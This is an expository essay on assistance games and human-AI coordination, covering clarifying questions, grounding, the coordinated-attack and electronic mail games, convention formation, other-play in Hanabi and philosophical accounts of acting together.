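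In the task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the human doesn't find out how the assistant has interpreted the side block until the assistant finishes the shape by placing the last block. If the assistant could first hold its block over the top position, a human who wanted A could shake their head. The two of them wouldn't need to share a code in which the side means A, and the assistant's low starting probability for A would lead to a delay of a second or two instead of the wrong shape. The human would also be more likely to recognise the gesture as a question, because holding a block still in mid-air doesn't help build the shape.

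## Can questions, confirmations and repairs be added to the game?

A designer can easily add a question to an assistance game as one more action with a penalty. Under the best policy, the assistant then asks whenever the answer is worth more than the penalty.

### What is a question worth?

The two-shape task can illustrate the calculation, although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not include questions in it. Suppose a literal assistant has seen the human place a block at the side and gives shape A a probability of one third. The side block fits both shapes, so the pair will end with 2 points if the assistant completes the right shape and 0 if it doesn't.

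The best guess, B, is right two times in three, so guessing earns 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 points on average. If the assistant asked "A or B?" and always understood the answer, the pair would always get 2 points. The question is therefore worth up to 2/3 of a point.

Suppose the assistant misreads one answer in ten. If it hears "A", its probability for A rises from 0.33 to 0.82. If it hears "B", its probability for B rises from 0.67 to 0.95. In both cases it should build the shape it heard, and it will be right nine times in ten, for an average of 1.8. The question is still worth about 0.47.

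A second check is worth much less, and its value depends on the first answer:

| First answer heard | Confidence in that shape | Reward if it builds now | Reward after one more check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" (surprising) | 0.82 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 0.16 |
| "B" (expected) | 0.95 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0 |

A check can change what the assistant builds only after a surprising "A", when hearing "B" would cancel the first answer. After an expected "B", one contrary answer would still leave B more likely.

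The result closely resembles a grounding criterion. If each check deducts c points, another check is worthwhile only while the assistant's confidence in the likelier shape is below 0.9 − c/2. With a deduction of 0.1, the limit is 0.85, so the assistant checks a surprising answer but not an expected one. With a deduction of 0.3, the limit falls to 0.75, and the assistant builds after either answer without checking. If every block counted for ten times as many points and the deduction stayed at 0.3, the limit would be 0.885, and the assistant would go back to checking a surprising answer.

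This calculation covers only the next question. Two contrary answers in a row would overturn an expected "B", so further checks could still be worthwhile if the penalty for each were less than about 0.06. The calculation also treats the misreadings as independent. If Ana and Ben mean different things by "side", repeating the question will probably repeat the mistake, so Ben needs to ask in another way.

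How much a question seems worth also depends on the assistant's model of the human. A pragmatic assistant would be certain of A after the side block and see no value in asking. But if the human was working alone, A would be right only one time in three, so the pair would earn 2/3 on average and asking would have been worth 4/3.

It is harder to quantify the burden of a question. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), a program gains a point for a correct final answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and receives a penalty for each question. The penalty represents the teacher's patience, and without it the program would learn to ask at every step. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) notes that difficult questions frustrate people, so its robot looks for questions that are easy to answer and decides when to stop asking.

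More recent work focuses on what to ask. People who teach a robot convey some aspects of a task better than others, so the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) identifies the aspects that the teaching covered poorly and asks about those. In simulations with few questions, it did up to 30.8% better than a standard method. In a study with people, better-directed questions and explanations of what to attend to each helped the robot learn, and the two worked best together.

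### Choosing between acting and repairing

Spoken dialogue systems used this kind of reasoning well before anyone defined assistance games. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes two prototypes at Microsoft, one that moved through presentation slides on command and one that acted as a front-desk receptionist. Both estimated the probability of trouble at each of four levels, which were based on Clark's levels of understanding. They then chose the response with the highest expected utility, such as carrying out the request, asking for a repeat or confirming a guess.

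In one exchange, a visitor mentions a friend on the third floor and asks whether to call him or have the receptionist get him. The speech recogniser garbles this, but a camera shows that the visitor is facing the system. The most likely goal, asking for directions, has a probability of only about one half. The system infers that the trouble is probably with the words, says it may not have heard properly, and asks for a repeat. This tells the visitor that speaking more clearly may be enough.

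The slide system could also ignore remarks that a presenter addressed to the audience. When a user kept rejecting its guesses, it first asked for confirmation. After the third turn, it switched to troubleshooting because the probability that the whole exchange had broken down was high enough. Paek and Horvitz support their design with sample interactions like these but do not report whether users got more done.

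A companion report, Horvitz and Paek (2000), in *Grounding Criterion*, offers an explicit way to determine when understanding is sufficient. Thompson (2009), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Grounding for Referential Communication Tasks*, explains the reasoning for a listener who may or may not have understood. A repair helps if the listener has misunderstood and wastes effort otherwise. The listener should therefore start one when the probability of having understood is below

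saving from a needed repair ÷ (saving from a needed repair + waste from a needless one).

If a needed repair saves nine seconds and a needless one wastes one second, the threshold is 0.9. In this formula, the speaker is part of the environment and makes no decisions about how clearly to speak. The computer user had much the same role in the early model of assistance by Fern and colleagues.

### Grounding with two players

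Thompson gives both partners a choice. In the basic game, the director knows which of two settings opens a lock and sends the builder a message, which may arrive garbled. The builder then picks a setting. The pair gains M if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. The director can pay for a clearer message, and should do so when

extra cost ÷ (M + L) < reduction in the chance of error.

If M and L are both 1, cutting the chance of error from 20% to 10% is worth up to 0.2. The grounding criterion follows from this trade-off. Thompson defines it as the level of shared confidence that the partners reach under their best policies before the builder acts, so nobody has to set it in advance.

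The model predicts that partners will put more into each turn when turns take more time or effort, and will use shorter instalments when mistakes have worse consequences. Thompson tested this with 12 pairs of students who solved online jigsaw puzzles by typing. Each message scrolled across the screen and disappeared. For half of the puzzles, the text moved at a third of the speed, and the sender could not type another message until it had finished.

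Directors sent 232 messages with the slow text and 493 with the fast text. The total word counts were similar, at 3,989 and 3,926, so the average message was about twice as long with the slow text. This fits the prediction, although slow text is also easier to read, which gave directors another reason to write long messages.

The prediction about mistakes did less well. For half the pairs, choosing a wrong piece restarted the whole puzzle, but this made no clear difference to the directors' messages. Pairs chose a wrong piece only 16 times in the whole experiment, so Thompson suspects the threat rarely mattered to them. The results are good evidence that people respond to the cost of a turn, but they don't establish that people weigh it against the risk of error, as the model assumes.

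Thompson also concedes that the game is too coarse to represent much of face-to-face interaction, where nods and other movements overlap with speech. Modeling these signals as separate moves would require an enormous game.

### Questions and instructions without a fixed code

In these models, a designer decides which actions count as questions. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) did not specify this in advance. They trained two programs together, and only one had information about which objects to collect. The programs could move but not send messages.

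In one task, the pair shared a small L-shaped area with a single object, and each could see only the cells next to it. In half of the rounds, the assistant already knew whether to collect the object, and its partner lost points for moving, so the partner had little reason to volunteer the information. After training, an assistant that didn't know moved into its partner's view. The partner then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. Woodward and colleagues regard the assistant's move as a question and the partner's response as an answer.

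Nobody had instructed the assistant to ask, so the questioning emerged from the shared reward. But the movement worked as a question only because the two programs had learned together, and Woodward and colleagues did not try this task with people.

Woodward and colleagues asked ten people to collect fruit with assistants trained in a similar way. People scored 4.2 on average with an assistant and 3.8 alone, while the assistants scored 4.6 with the programs they had trained with. The assistant pursued the wrong fruit in 12% of its games with people. In the remaining games, people did as well as the training partners. The researchers think the assistants had adapted too closely to those partners. In another of their tasks, each trained pair tended to begin by moving in the same direction every time, but the direction differed from pair to pair.

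The game can also determine when an assistant should ask a question. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares an assistant with a robot that has to finish learning what the human wants before it acts. The assistant can make pie dough, which every pie needs, and find out about the filling later. It can therefore avoid asking about things that turn out not to matter.

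People often give instructions without being asked, but they leave a lot out. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) add such instructions to an assistance game in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. The modeled human first makes a plan for both players, then carries out their own part, expects the assistant to do the rest, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned actions.

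To infer the human's goal, the assistant estimates how likely the human's actions and words would be under each possible goal, using a language model to score the words, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In one example, the human asks for "the red key" when there are several red keys. The assistant looks for the one that fits the human's apparent plan, whereas a literal instruction follower might pick up any of them. In another example, the human puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer how many the human wants.

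An instruction can be as informative as an answer. Suppose Ana says "next to it" nine times in ten when she wants shape A and one time in ten when she wants B. Hearing those words would raise Ben's probability for A from 0.33 to 0.82, as the noisy answer did.

The assistant can draw a false conclusion if it treats its own actions as evidence about the human's plan. If it has been standing still, it could conclude that the plan requires no help, because it would have moved if the plan had needed help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prevent this by updating the assistant's beliefs only on the human's actions.

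Their assistant's guesses closely matched those of human raters, and it was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images. But only the human can speak in this game. The assistant also chooses its actions with a shortcut that assumes its uncertainty will disappear after the current step. With that shortcut, it would assign no value to asking a question even if it could ask one.

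### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

Clark and Brennan accept that understanding can never be perfect. The coordinated attack problem, a puzzle from computer science, shows how far partners are from perfect understanding when a message may get lost.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but either army will lose if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but then has the same worry about whether the confirmation arrived.

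If messages can be lost, no number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose a plan did guarantee that neither army ever attacks alone, and take any exchange that leads both to attack. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. The other general would then have to attack too, without having received it. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so the generals would attack without exchanging any messages.

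In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this into the electronic mail game, in which players can accept some risk. In a version with round numbers, an opportunity arises one time in four, and only the first player sees it. If both players then act, each gains 1. A player who acts alone, or when there is no opportunity, loses 2. A player who doesn't act gets 0. When the opportunity arises, the first player's computer sends a message, the second player's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

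The players can reason as follows:

- A second player who receives nothing gives the opportunity a probability of only 3%, and stays put.
- A first player who gets no reply knows that either the message or the reply got lost. The probability that it was the message is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or 53%, and in that case the second player is staying put. Acting would bring at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58, so the first player stays put too.
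- A second player whose confirmation goes unanswered faces the same odds about the first player, and also stays put.

The same argument applies to each further message, so neither player acts even after twenty. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that real players would still hold back after seventeen.

The players could do better without the confirmations. If the first message is the only one, its sender is 90% sure that it arrived. Acting is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 to the sender, if the other player acts on receiving the message. Automatic confirmations prevent this because a sender who doesn't receive one becomes less sure that the message arrived.

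An assistance game makes the problem less severe because both players share every loss. If the second player acts alone, the first player also loses 2, so staying put is no longer safe. The pair does well if the first player always takes the opportunity and the second acts on the first message, whether or not the confirmations arrive. Each must still expect the other to do this, since neither gains by acting if the other always stays put.

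The problem does not arise in the two-shape task because the assistant places the last block. The human has nothing left to decide, so she doesn't need to know whether the assistant understood. It would be different if Ana were about to let go of a heavy beam because she thought Ben was holding the other end.

### Common belief and shared scenes

Partners who can't have common knowledge can still have something close to it. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined common p-belief, where p is a probability. Thompson uses their definition, which has two steps:

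- An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it happens, each partner gives it a probability of at least p.
- A fact is common p-belief if such an event has happened and, whenever it happens, each partner gives the fact a probability of at least p.

Suppose a director says "side" or "top" equally often, and the builder mishears one message in ten. When the director says "side" and the builder hears "side", neither can be certain that the message was heard correctly, but each gives this event a probability of 0.9. The event is therefore common 0.9-belief, meaning that each is at least 90% sure of it, at least 90% sure that the other is at least 90% sure, and so on, without either having to work through the levels.

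This also explains the electronic mail game. When only one message is sent, its arrival makes the opportunity common 0.9-belief. But when every message received is confirmed, including the confirmations, the opportunity never becomes common p-belief for any p above one half, however many messages arrive.

High common belief does not guarantee success. When the builder mishears "side" as "top", both partners are still 90% confident that they have understood each other. Thompson shows that both can follow the best available policy and still fail.

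Common p-belief defines the kind of event that partners need, but not how they find one. In 1981, Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall suggested that people use what are now known as the copresence heuristics. Two people look for evidence that they were both present with the thing in question, rather than checking what each knows about the other's knowledge. They may both be looking at it, have talked about it, or belong to a community in which everyone knows it.

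According to *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration*, Clark and Marshall recognised that making information accessible is not enough unless people also make further assumptions. If Ana lifts a block in front of Ben, she has to assume that he is paying attention at that moment and will draw the obvious conclusion. Each assumption can be wrong, so the chance that they all hold limits how high p can be.

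In the two-shape task, the assistant can hold its block over the top position, its best guess, instead of asking a question. Suppose the human is watching and objects only if the guess is wrong, and the assistant misses one objection in ten. It then completes the right shape 97% of the time and earns 1.93 on average, compared with 1.8 for the spoken question. The human has to respond only one time in three. But if the human has looked away, the assistant learns nothing from silence and the average falls back to 4/3.

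### What remains hard

Misunderstandings are hardest to catch when neither partner suspects them. Suppose the assistant in the two-shape task expects people to want B, checks every surprising answer, and asks again whenever two answers cancel out. When someone who wants B is misheard as wanting A, the assistant checks and usually finds the mistake. When someone who wants A is misheard as wanting B, the assistant builds B without checking, because it expected that answer. About 11% of the people who want A end up with B, while only about 1% of those who want B end up with A. The policy works well on average but much less well for people with unusual wishes.

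The assistant may also be wrong about how often it misreads people. If the true rate is three in ten instead of one in ten, asking once earns 1.4 points, not the 1.8 it expects. Paek and Horvitz's system could rely less on its own estimates after users had repeatedly corrected it. This helps only if users notice the mistakes and say so.

A missing goal can be worse, because it can make the assistant certain of the wrong goal. Suppose the human wants a straight tower of four blocks, which is not on the assistant's list, and places the third block on top. Of the two shapes on the list, only B has a block there. The assistant concludes that the human wants B, sees no value in asking, and puts its own block at the side.

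Adding "something else" to the list of possible goals would give the assistant a reason to hesitate, but it would still need to find out what the something else was. People usually do this by asking an open question and understanding an answer they had not anticipated. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect a robot to lose confidence and stop if it sees a move that is unlikely under every goal, such as a block placed far from the others, but the tower builder's move looks normal. In *AvE* (2020), the assistant instead tries to increase the person's control over the environment without inferring a goal. It therefore doesn't need a complete list, but it can't finish the tower for someone because it never works out the goal.

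The human can also be wrong about what the assistant believes. If the assistant might mishear, the human can't calculate its belief exactly, so the assistant has a reason to reveal it, for instance by holding up a block before placing it. Thompson's model covers this kind of uncertainty, but it assumes that both partners know how often messages go wrong and what policy the other follows.

Real users often don't know what an assistant can do. The human in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model plans for both players, which requires knowing the assistant's abilities. Suppose a user wrongly thinks the assistant can't open doors, and walks a long way round to avoid one. An assistant that relies on this model may conclude that the user wants something along the longer route. It could prevent this mistake by mentioning that it can open doors, but it has a reason to do so only if its model of the user includes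 the possibility that the user doesn't know this.

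## Can a formal model explain how partners form conventions?

A question helps only if both partners recognize it as a question and interpret the answer the same way. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want shape A or shape B, and can tell Ben which one only by tapping the table once or twice. Ben then builds one of the shapes, and the pair gains a point if it is the one Ana wanted.

| | Ben reads one tap as A | Ben reads one tap as B |
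|---|---|---|
| Ana taps once for A, twice for B | 1 point | 0 points |
| Ana taps once for B, twice for A | 0 points | 1 point |

Ana may tap once for A because that worked with her last partner, while Ben's last partner taught him that one tap means B. Each code would work perfectly with a partner who shared it, but together they fail every time. They would do better if Ben ignored the taps and always built A, because he would be right half the time.

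In the two-shape task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a block on top fits only B, so the blocks suggest a code. Taps have no such connection to the shapes. Both codes earn the same reward, so the reward gives neither player a reason to prefer one. If Ben could see the score, he could change how he interpreted Ana's signals after a single failure and be right from then on, as long as she didn't change her code at the same time.

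### Learning a code from the score

In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game, each round gives a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward for the response it chose, but not the reward a different response would have earned. The human knows the goal and can work out both.

The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. The shortfall is

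(1 − 1/e) × (total for the best fixed pair) − (total the players earned),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds, the players have a shortfall only if they earn less than 569.

The comparison uses 63% of the best total because finding the best code can be very hard. Suppose the human has six possible plans and two signals, which don't affect the reward themselves. The assistant has three possible responses, the first suited to plans 1 to 3, the second to plans 4 to 6, and the third to plans 2 to 5. With two signals, the assistant can use only two responses, and the best choice is the first two, which together cover all six plans. A method that starts with the response that suits the most plans picks the third, and can then add only one more plan.

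With k signals, each step of this simple method closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total. This fraction rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows, so the method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. The computer scientist Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is intractable for problems of this kind, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use his result to prove their own limit. Their method guarantees the same share, but it is more elaborate because a human's actions usually affect the reward as well as carrying information.

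This limit does not come from misunderstanding, because it would still hold if one planner chose both players' policies. It is a worst case for large games. In the tapping game, Ben has only four policies to compare, so the best ones are easy to find.

Coordinating is a further difficulty. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the human plans a policy for both players, carries out the human half, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant keeps a separate record for each human action, tries different responses, and favours those that have earned the most reward. Because the human's plan stays mostly fixed while the assistant adapts, the two avoid changing codes at the same time.

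The human changes the plan roughly √T times over T rounds, and after each change the assistant has to learn again by trial and error. An assistant that adapts to p changes loses about √(pT) points, which is T^(3/4) when p = √T.

The loss is smaller if the players agree beforehand on a table for naming the assistant's policies and a random sequence that announces a change. In a game with two signals and a million rounds, this sequence is 40 actions long, so it is very unlikely to occur by accident. In the tapping game, Ana could then name one of Ben's four policies with two more taps. Ben no longer has to experiment, and the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2).

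| Rounds | Shortfall growing as T^(3/4) | Shortfall growing as T^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 points, or 0.1 per round | 100 points, or 0.01 per round |
| 1,000,000 | about 31,600 points, or 0.03 per round | 1,000 points, or 0.001 per round |

These figures leave out factors that depend on the number of actions and on the logarithm of T, so they show only how fast the two shortfalls grow.

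Both rates are upper bounds, each guaranteeing that one particular method loses no more than this, so the difference between the columns does not establish the value of prior common ground. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether another method could achieve T^(1/2) without the table. To show that the table is worth this much, they would have to prove that no method can do as well without it.

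They do prove that some games force a shortfall of order √T on any pair of players. But the proof uses a game in which the human has only one action and so can't signal anything, and it measures the shortfall from the best total instead of from 63% of it. The proof therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, players lose by lacking a common code. The two methods do illustrate how common ground can help. If one partner can announce a new code and spell it out, the other doesn't have to discover it.

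The guarantees also require that earlier play doesn't influence later goals. If an opponent could choose each goal after studying the players' habits, players with three goals and two signals would score at least a sixth of a point less per round, on average, than the best fixed pair. People don't choose their goals to defeat their assistants, but Ana may still decide she wants a window because of how the wall turned out.

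### Learning what a partner's words mean

People need far fewer rounds than this. The tangram pairs had settled on most of their names by the sixth, partly because they began with English words that already suggested some figures more than others. Rational speech act models describe this kind of reasoning. In these models, a speaker chooses words by imagining how a listener would interpret them. For an utterance u and an intended object o, the speaker calculates

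score(u) = (1 − w) · log L(o | u) − w · cost(u),

where L(o | u) is the probability that a literal listener would pick o after hearing u, and w sets how much the speaker cares about saving words. The speaker is most likely to choose the utterance with the highest score. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the utterance to the object, much as a pragmatic assistant works backwards from a block.

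In the basic version, both partners use the same dictionary to calculate L, which rules out the tapping problem by assumption. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single dictionary with a set of possible ones. Each partner assigns probabilities to the dictionaries the other might be using and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every exchange.

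One of their simulations is essentially the tapping game, with two words, two objects and no initial preference. The speaker picks a word at random and the listener guesses which object it means. If the guess is right, both conclude that the word means that object. They also conclude that the other word probably means the other object, since otherwise the speaker could have used it. They then keep using the words this way, so a random first choice becomes a stable code.

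A wrong guess can lead to another. Suppose the speaker says the first word for A and the listener picks B. The speaker now has evidence that this listener takes the word to mean B, while the listener learns that this speaker uses it for A. If both adapt, the speaker will try the second word for A, and the listener will take that to mean B. They are like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The simulated pairs break this pattern because their choices are partly random and they give recent rounds more weight than old ones. Across 1,000 simulated pairs, accuracy rose over 30 rounds.

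A second simulation reproduces the way partners shorten their descriptions. The speaker now has four words and can combine two of them. Two of the words each have a 55% chance of meaning the right object to the listener. Using one of them misleads the listener 45% of the time, while using both misleads the listener only when both mean the wrong object, which happens about 20% of the time. When the two words conflict, the listener learns nothing, but in the model that is much less harmful than being misled. So the speaker's messages start out averaging about 1.5 words. As successes accumulate, each word becomes reliable on its own, so a second word is no longer worth the effort and the average falls to about one.

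The model can also explain what happened when the tangram builders changed. In the model, a speaker has separate beliefs about each partner and more general beliefs about the community, so a speaker who meets a stranger falls back on the general ones and uses longer descriptions again. If several partners use a name in the same way, the speaker begins to expect the next one to do so too. Hawkins and colleagues cite an earlier drawing game that showed this gradual change, though it involved only four communities of eight people.

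The designers supply the evidence of understanding themselves by showing both players, after every round, which object the speaker meant and which one the listener chose. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people get such evidence from nods, puzzled looks, clarification questions and what the partner does next, but they leave these for later work. The model therefore explains well how a name spreads from one successful use to the next, but it assumes the grounding by which partners learn that they have succeeded.

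### Where the names for towers come from

A dictionary also needs a list of things to name. The pairs who repeatedly built the same block towers had to notice that four blocks formed a unit before they could call it a "long C". McCarthy and colleagues combine the speech model with a program that finds recurring pieces. The program starts with commands for placing a horizontal or vertical block and for moving left or right. After each trial, it adds a longer sequence as a single command if this shortens the descriptions of past scenes enough to outweigh a penalty for a bigger vocabulary.

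Given the same sequences of scenes as the human pairs, the program learned whole towers for a wide range of penalties. But it always learned parts of towers first, and people rarely named those parts. McCarthy and colleagues don't know whether people failed to see the parts as units or saw them and didn't bother to name them.

The simulated director used the new commands more when it gave more weight to brevity. With a weight of zero, it kept describing single blocks. With a weight above 0.5, it had replaced nearly all block descriptions by the third round, but the builder made more errors. With a weight of about 0.3, it changed roughly as gradually as people did. This supports the idea that people trade effort against the risk of confusion, but the researchers chose the weight by comparing the results with the human data.

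Both players also received the same new units at the same time, so the director never had to name something that the builder had not yet noticed. The model can't refer to earlier trials, which human directors often did around the time they began naming towers.

Maeda and colleagues add gestures to this kind of model. Their simulated players start with agreed names for single blocks and positions, and with five larger units that the researchers chose: the three towers and two partial ones. There are 120 ways to match five labels with five units, and the players initially consider all of them equally likely. Over four rounds, the instructions shorten from six steps per tower towards two, one for the tower and one for its position. The model doesn't explain how people come to see the units or invent the gestures. Its equal starting probabilities also don't account for resemblance between a gesture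 and a unit, such as a T-shaped gesture for a T-shaped tower.

The model also matches the behaviour of two groups of directors, one that came to favour brief words with gestures and one that came to favour words alone, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. For the last round, the researchers adjusted each group's two costs, for speaking and for gesturing, until the model produced the observed mix of three message types. The three shares must add up to one, so only two are independent, and a close match was to be expected with two adjustable costs. The fitted costs describe the difference between the groups but don't explain why it arose.

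In *PACE*, Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024) object that the builder in McCarthy and colleagues' model already has a meaning for instructions that nobody has used yet. The director and builder in *PACE* are neural networks that start with no agreed signals and learn them by building. The director searches for recurring pieces much as McCarthy and colleagues' director does, but then has to find out whether a new term works.

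The model keeps a reliability score for each term. A new term starts at 0, and each success moves its score halfway to 1. The director scores a whole instruction by multiplying the scores of its terms, then multiplying by 0.99 for each term, which slightly favours short instructions. A tower described with four perfectly reliable block terms scores 0.99⁴, or 0.961. A new name for the whole tower overtakes this after six successes in a row, when it reaches 0.974. Until then, the director uses the name mainly in the one choice in ten that it makes at random, so the required run of successes works rather like a grounding criterion.

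On average, instructions shrank from about ten terms to 4.9. A version that always chose the shortest instruction ended up with even shorter ones, but its accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new term appeared and eventually stopped recovering. The cautious version kept a term for two stacked vertical blocks and dropped the term for a rotated H, a shape less than a twentieth as common. It eventually stopped adding terms, even though their number had no fixed limit.

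Because the networks start from nothing, they need a great deal of practice. They trained on 930 scenes, with 40 passes through them at each of 20 stages, or about 744,000 descriptions, while the human pairs had 12 trials. The training also adjusts both networks together, using the builder's errors to correct the director's signals directly, which two people can't do. Thomas and colleagues also give the builder the position of each piece, so the networks only have to agree on shapes.

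### Avoiding arbitrary codes

Programs that train together often develop a private code, as the pairs trained by Woodward and colleagues did. A designer whose assistant will work with strangers may prefer that it not do so. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn its value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two programs trained together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1. If each is then paired with a program from another pair, they will agree only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If they all chose the tenth lever instead, they would earn 0.9 with any partner.

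Their method, other-play, finds that solution by randomly relabelling the game during training. The program plays with a copy of itself for which the nine equal levers have changed places, so it can't gain by favouring one of them. In the tapping game, one tap and two taps would be swapped for the copy half the time, so every code would earn 1/2 on average. If Ana could instead point to a picture of the shape for a penalty of 0.1, the pair would earn 0.9, and other-play would choose pointing.

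Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 programs with each method, using colours as the interchangeable labels. They also trained some of the programs to predict whether cards were playable.

| Training | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained programs |
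|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| With other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| With card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| With both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

In one mismatched pair trained without other-play, a program gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with a program trained in both ways and one with a leading program trained without other-play. They averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The second program had scored 21 with separately trained programs of the same design, so people may still struggle to understand a code that similar programs share.

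Other-play needs a list of which labels are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding these labels is computationally hard. They get competitive results without such a list by training a series of players, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method without success, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the players at once.

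The designers of two assistants must also agree to use other-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may not need to agree on much more. The researchers varied the details of the code used to train programs for the cooperative game Yokai. Programs from 11 different versions of the code averaged 4.85 points when paired across versions, compared with 4.89 for separately trained programs from the same version. The study covers one game and one underlying learning method, and the researchers had already dropped 11 other versions whose programs played badly even with their training partners.

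Other-play leaves out much of what people use to coordinate. It treats the labels as meaningless, which rules out the obvious choices that Schelling's couple relied on in the department store. Ana and Ben might well guess that one tap means A because A comes first in the alphabet, but other-play would discard that clue. It also prepares a policy for a single meeting and fixes it before the partners meet. An assistant trained this way might understand Ana's first careful description of a tower, but the training doesn't reward it for learning that she now calls the tower "the long C".

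## Is a shared reward the same as a shared goal?

Even if Ana and Ben have settled all their codes and never misread each other, they could be building a house together or Ben could be building one for Ana. Both players in an assistance game receive the same reward, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from wanting the same things. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. Its one fixed objective should be to get the human as much reward as possible.

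Two people who build something together usually share more than a score. Philosophers disagree about what else they share.

### What does acting together require?

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts from the way one person organises a long activity. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston has to buy a ticket, can't also fly to Paris, and can decide later how to get from the airport to the house. Bratman argues that two people can act together by using the same capacity for planning, provided that their intentions connect in the right ways. He lists five conditions, which the standard assistance game meets only in part:

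| Condition | Two people travelling to Boston | The standard assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it | Each intends that both of them go | Both policies aim at the same reward |
| Each intends to succeed partly through the other's intention | Neither plans to get the other there in the trunk of a car | Not required: a correct block earns a point whatever the partner intended |
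| Their plans mesh and they respond to each other | One helps with the other's luggage | Yes, if they play an optimal pair of policies |
| Each will keep the intention only if the other does | Neither wants to go alone | No: the goal parameter never changes and nobody can withdraw |
| All this is out in the open | Each has evidence of the other's intentions | Yes, by assumption |

The second row matters once Ben knows the plan. If Ana builds slowly and gets in his way, he could earn more points by moving the blocks out of her reach. The reward can depend on both players' actions, so a designer could add a reward for building together, but the definition doesn't require one.

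Bratman claims only that his five conditions are sufficient, so a pair that fails two of them might still be acting together in some other way. *A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) gives a much less demanding account. A person needs to keep in mind the goal and their own task, and to have some sense that they can't reach the goal alone, but they don't need a detailed idea of their partner's plan. Two people carrying a table downstairs may need little more than this and close attention to each other's movements. An assistance game could satisfy this account fairly easily.

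The philosopher Margaret Gilbert requires more than Bratman does. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue, unlike a stranger on the same pavement, is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert's *Simple theory of acting together* describes this as a kind of authority that gives each walker the standing to demand that the other keep walking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, she traces this standing to a joint commitment, which begins only when everyone has expressed readiness and ends only when everyone agrees to end it.

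Bratman replies that obligations often accompany shared activity without being part of it. Two raiders can plunder a village together, yet neither has a moral duty to do his share of the looting. Members of a string quartet can play superbly while insisting that they owe each other nothing. Gilbert answers that she means a special, non-moral kind of obligation, which exists even between raiders. To some critics, this seems to just restate the point in dispute.

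Asking people has not settled whether joint action requires commitment. In *Intuitions about joint commitment*, a large sample of people judged controlled scenarios. The study found hints of a link between the two, but no evidence that people consider commitment essential to joint action.

Clark's account of commitment deals with smaller steps. In *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, Clark (2006) follows two people, Ann and Burton, as they assemble a television stand. Ann asks whether they should put in a crosspiece, and Burton agrees that they can. They do the whole job this way, agreeing on which piece comes next, how to turn it, who will hold it and who will attach it. A proposal commits only the person who makes it. Clark notes in the chapter *Joint commitment* that a person can ask a stranger the way to City Hall, but the stranger may be unable to help.

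### The duty to tell

Computer scientists took up these questions because they wanted to build agents that could work in teams. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers. The first will lead until the second knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

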